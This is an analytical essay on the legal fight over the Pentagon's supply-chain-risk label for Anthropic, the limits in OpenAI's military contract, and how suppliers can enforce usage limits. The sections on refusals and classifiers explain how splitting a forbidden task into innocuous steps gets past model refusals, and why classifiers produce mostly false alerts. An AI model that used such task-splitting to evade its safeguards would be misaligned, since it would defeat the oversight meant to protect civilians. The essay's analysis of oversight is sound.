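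Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" show that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading seems to have few limits, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

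The two courts also disagreed about free speech, although they relied on much the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being penalized, and that Hegseth acted only when it rejected a contract term. The California court replied, in effect, that the company's two limits had also gone unpunished for years. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

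The timing cannot show whether the reason was publicity or the contract dispute, because Amodei rejected the contract term and criticized the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. The memo is better evidence, and it supports the California court's view that publicity was at least part of the reason, though it also lists the contract terms among the grounds for concern.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three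 cases are a small basis for a forecast. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force.

Anthropic's lawsuits are about whether the government may punish a company for refusing its terms. Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's limits on what the Pentagon does with AI. The California court ruled for the company on nearly everything, but it accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

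### What OpenAI's contract forbids

On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three "red lines" and published some of the contract's language. The company thought its contract gave better guarantees than Anthropic's original one, but its public promises are broader than the published terms.

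| Subject | OpenAI's public red line | Published contract language |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No use to direct them "independently" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Automated decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |

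The contract's restriction on weapons applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, and officials can authorize autonomous weapons under it. Suppose they authorize a drone that searches for radars and attacks them by itself. If no law or policy requires human control of that drone, the published clause seems to let an OpenAI model direct it, although OpenAI's red line would forbid this.

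The clause therefore adds little to the rules the Pentagon already had to follow. But if the Pentagon broke its own policy on human control, it would also be breaking the contract, and OpenAI would have grounds to end the agreement.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen the limits. This matters because Trump has ordered a revision of the directive. But the published text gives the directive's date only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which could mean whatever policy is in force at the time. Other parts of the contract may settle this.

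Negotiation improved the terms on surveillance. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, one of the practices Amodei had objected to. The Pentagon thus accepted a fairly specific written limit just before it formally designated Anthropic a risk. OpenAI announced no similar change to the sentence on weapons.

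The unpublished parts of the contract could be stricter than the published clause. The amended version that The Intercept obtained has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out the whole section. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the signed agreement reflects the full red line against directing autonomous weapons. The published clause is narrower than that red line, so outsiders cannot use it to confirm the claim.

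Neither Anthropic's exceptions nor OpenAI's red line on weapons would stop an officer from asking a model to rank buildings and then approving its list. OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions might apply if the approval were a formality, but the contract would then need to include a way to determine whether the officer had really made the decision.

### Usage policies, refusals and classifiers

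A customer promises to follow a usage policy, but the supplier may be unable to check whether it does. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were "purely contractual". The company could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do. The military version scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know.

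A company can train a model to refuse certain requests without monitoring anyone. But the model has only the information that the user and the connected software provide. A request to pick the most valuable vehicle in a picture could come from an analyst, a war game or a program that launches missiles. A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. Stricter training would catch more of these cases but would also block legitimate work, such as planning defences against an enemy's autonomous drones.

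The Pentagon has reason to dislike refusals, since a model that stops mid-operation could endanger troops. Two documents released to The Intercept showed the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimize refusals. Both the Pentagon and OpenAI said the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision.

Classifiers are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. On the commercial version of Claude, they can intervene during a conversation. OpenAI says it will run and update classifiers on the Pentagon's system and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

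Even with a good classifier, people would have many alerts to review. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day, and ten break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. Staff would have to investigate all of them, and many would concern secret operations. They could raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, but would then miss more violations.

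These technical measures also carry a legal risk after the D.C. Circuit's decision. A classifier that blocks requests can stop the Pentagon from using a product, which a written limit alone cannot do. If the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive, a company with working controls may be easier to exclude than one with none. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, which is the kind of power that worried the Pentagon about Anthropic. The difference may be that OpenAI accepted the words "all lawful purposes".

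### Does keeping a model in the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it runs them only in the cloud (in data centres). It says such weapons would need "edge deployment", in which the model runs on the weapon or on a computer close to it.

This is correct for some weapons. A drone cannot use a distant model after jamming has cut its radio link, and a naval gun with seconds to stop a missile has no time for a remote model to respond. Large language models are also far too big for the computer in a small munition.

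But choosing a target and steering towards it are separate tasks, and different computers can do them. Suppose a surveillance drone sends pictures of a town to a data centre. A model there identifies one building as a headquarters and sends its coordinates to a missile battery, which fires automatically. The missile needs only a GPS receiver to reach the building. The combined system is an autonomous weapon because no person chose the target, even though no AI model runs on any weapon.

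The model's response time would not prevent this either. If the model takes five seconds to answer, a building will not have moved, but a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will have gone about 70 metres, so a drone sent to attack it would need its own tracking software. Small programs already do this, and the military could buy one from another supplier. Drawing on the case record, the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude could be set up to identify a target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack and launch a strike.

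Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out some designs but not autonomous weapons in general. Its advantage is that the model stays on computers where OpenAI may be able to record requests, change the filters and cut off access, though this depends on the contract terms. The Pentagon also used Claude through outside cloud providers, and Anthropic could not see its prompts.

To enforce its red line, OpenAI would have to know where the model's answers go. The model's answer would look the same whether the coordinates appeared on an officer's screen or went straight to a launcher. The company could refuse to let anyone connect its models to software that fires weapons, and inspect each new connection. That would be a much better safeguard than the location of the data centre.

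### Cleared staff and the power to leave

OpenAI says its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop". The February contract allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run American operations. Someone working there might well notice a colleague connecting a model to a launcher.

These engineers also help the military use the product, so their two jobs can conflict. Secrecy rules could prevent them from describing a violation to the public, or even to most people at OpenAI. The company has not said how many of these engineers there are or whether any of them can stop a use they object to. A handful of engineers could review how the military sets up a system, but not thousands of requests a day.

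OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation. This is a serious threat only if the military would struggle to replace the model. It would also be hard to carry out during a war, when withdrawing a tool might put soldiers at risk. Anthropic did not try to withdraw Claude after the designation. Amodei offered to keep supplying it at nominal cost for as long as the switch to another supplier took, and American forces reportedly used it in Iran in the meantime.

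Trump's June memorandum has since made it harder for suppliers to withdraw suddenly. It aims to stop them from disabling or changing systems the military depends on. Depending on how officials apply it, OpenAI might need permission to tighten a classifier as well as to switch off its model.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has shown that a supplier can enforce its terms against a military customer. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit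 of Israel's defence ministry.

Microsoft could switch the services off without anyone's cooperation because they ran on its own computers. It investigated by checking its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without reading the customer's files.

Detection worked less well. The surveillance system had reportedly been running since 2022, and a review that Microsoft announced in May 2025 had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking its terms. Enforcement depended on information leaked to journalists, which Smith acknowledged the company could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments to customers.

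The effect on the unit was probably limited too. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but could not prevent it from continuing. It also kept its other business with the Israeli military, which limited what both sides lost. Israel also had much less power over Microsoft than the Pentagon has over an American supplier.

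### When the customer can buy elsewhere

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly. In May 2026 it signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to DW. Oracle was the eighth, and the announcement gave the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" (The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*). One supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, so some limits may remain in contracts that outsiders have not seen.

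Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of uses the company considered unsafe, which has some value if Claude really was too unreliable for them. But there is no public evidence that the refusal reduced what the Pentagon may do with AI overall. If the Pentagon uses another company's model that is equally unreliable, the danger to civilians and soldiers is much the same.

A supplier has more influence when its product is hard to replace. In April, weeks after the government had called Anthropic a threat, officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. This did not bring back Anthropic's two limits, but it suggests that a company well ahead of its competitors could win terms that others could not, at least until they caught up.

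Suppliers could also insist on a limit together. If every leading developer required the same written ban, the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals case, and OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. But OpenAI accepted language that Anthropic considered inadequate, and said it hoped other companies would do the same.

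A united group of companies would have to include the makers of open models, which anyone can download, change and run. One of the Pentagon's new suppliers, Reflection, builds such models. A developer can attach conditions to an open model's licence, but it cannot monitor how an army uses the model, update the safeguards on the army's copy or take that copy back. A law passed by Congress would apply whichever model the Pentagon used, including one it had downloaded for free.
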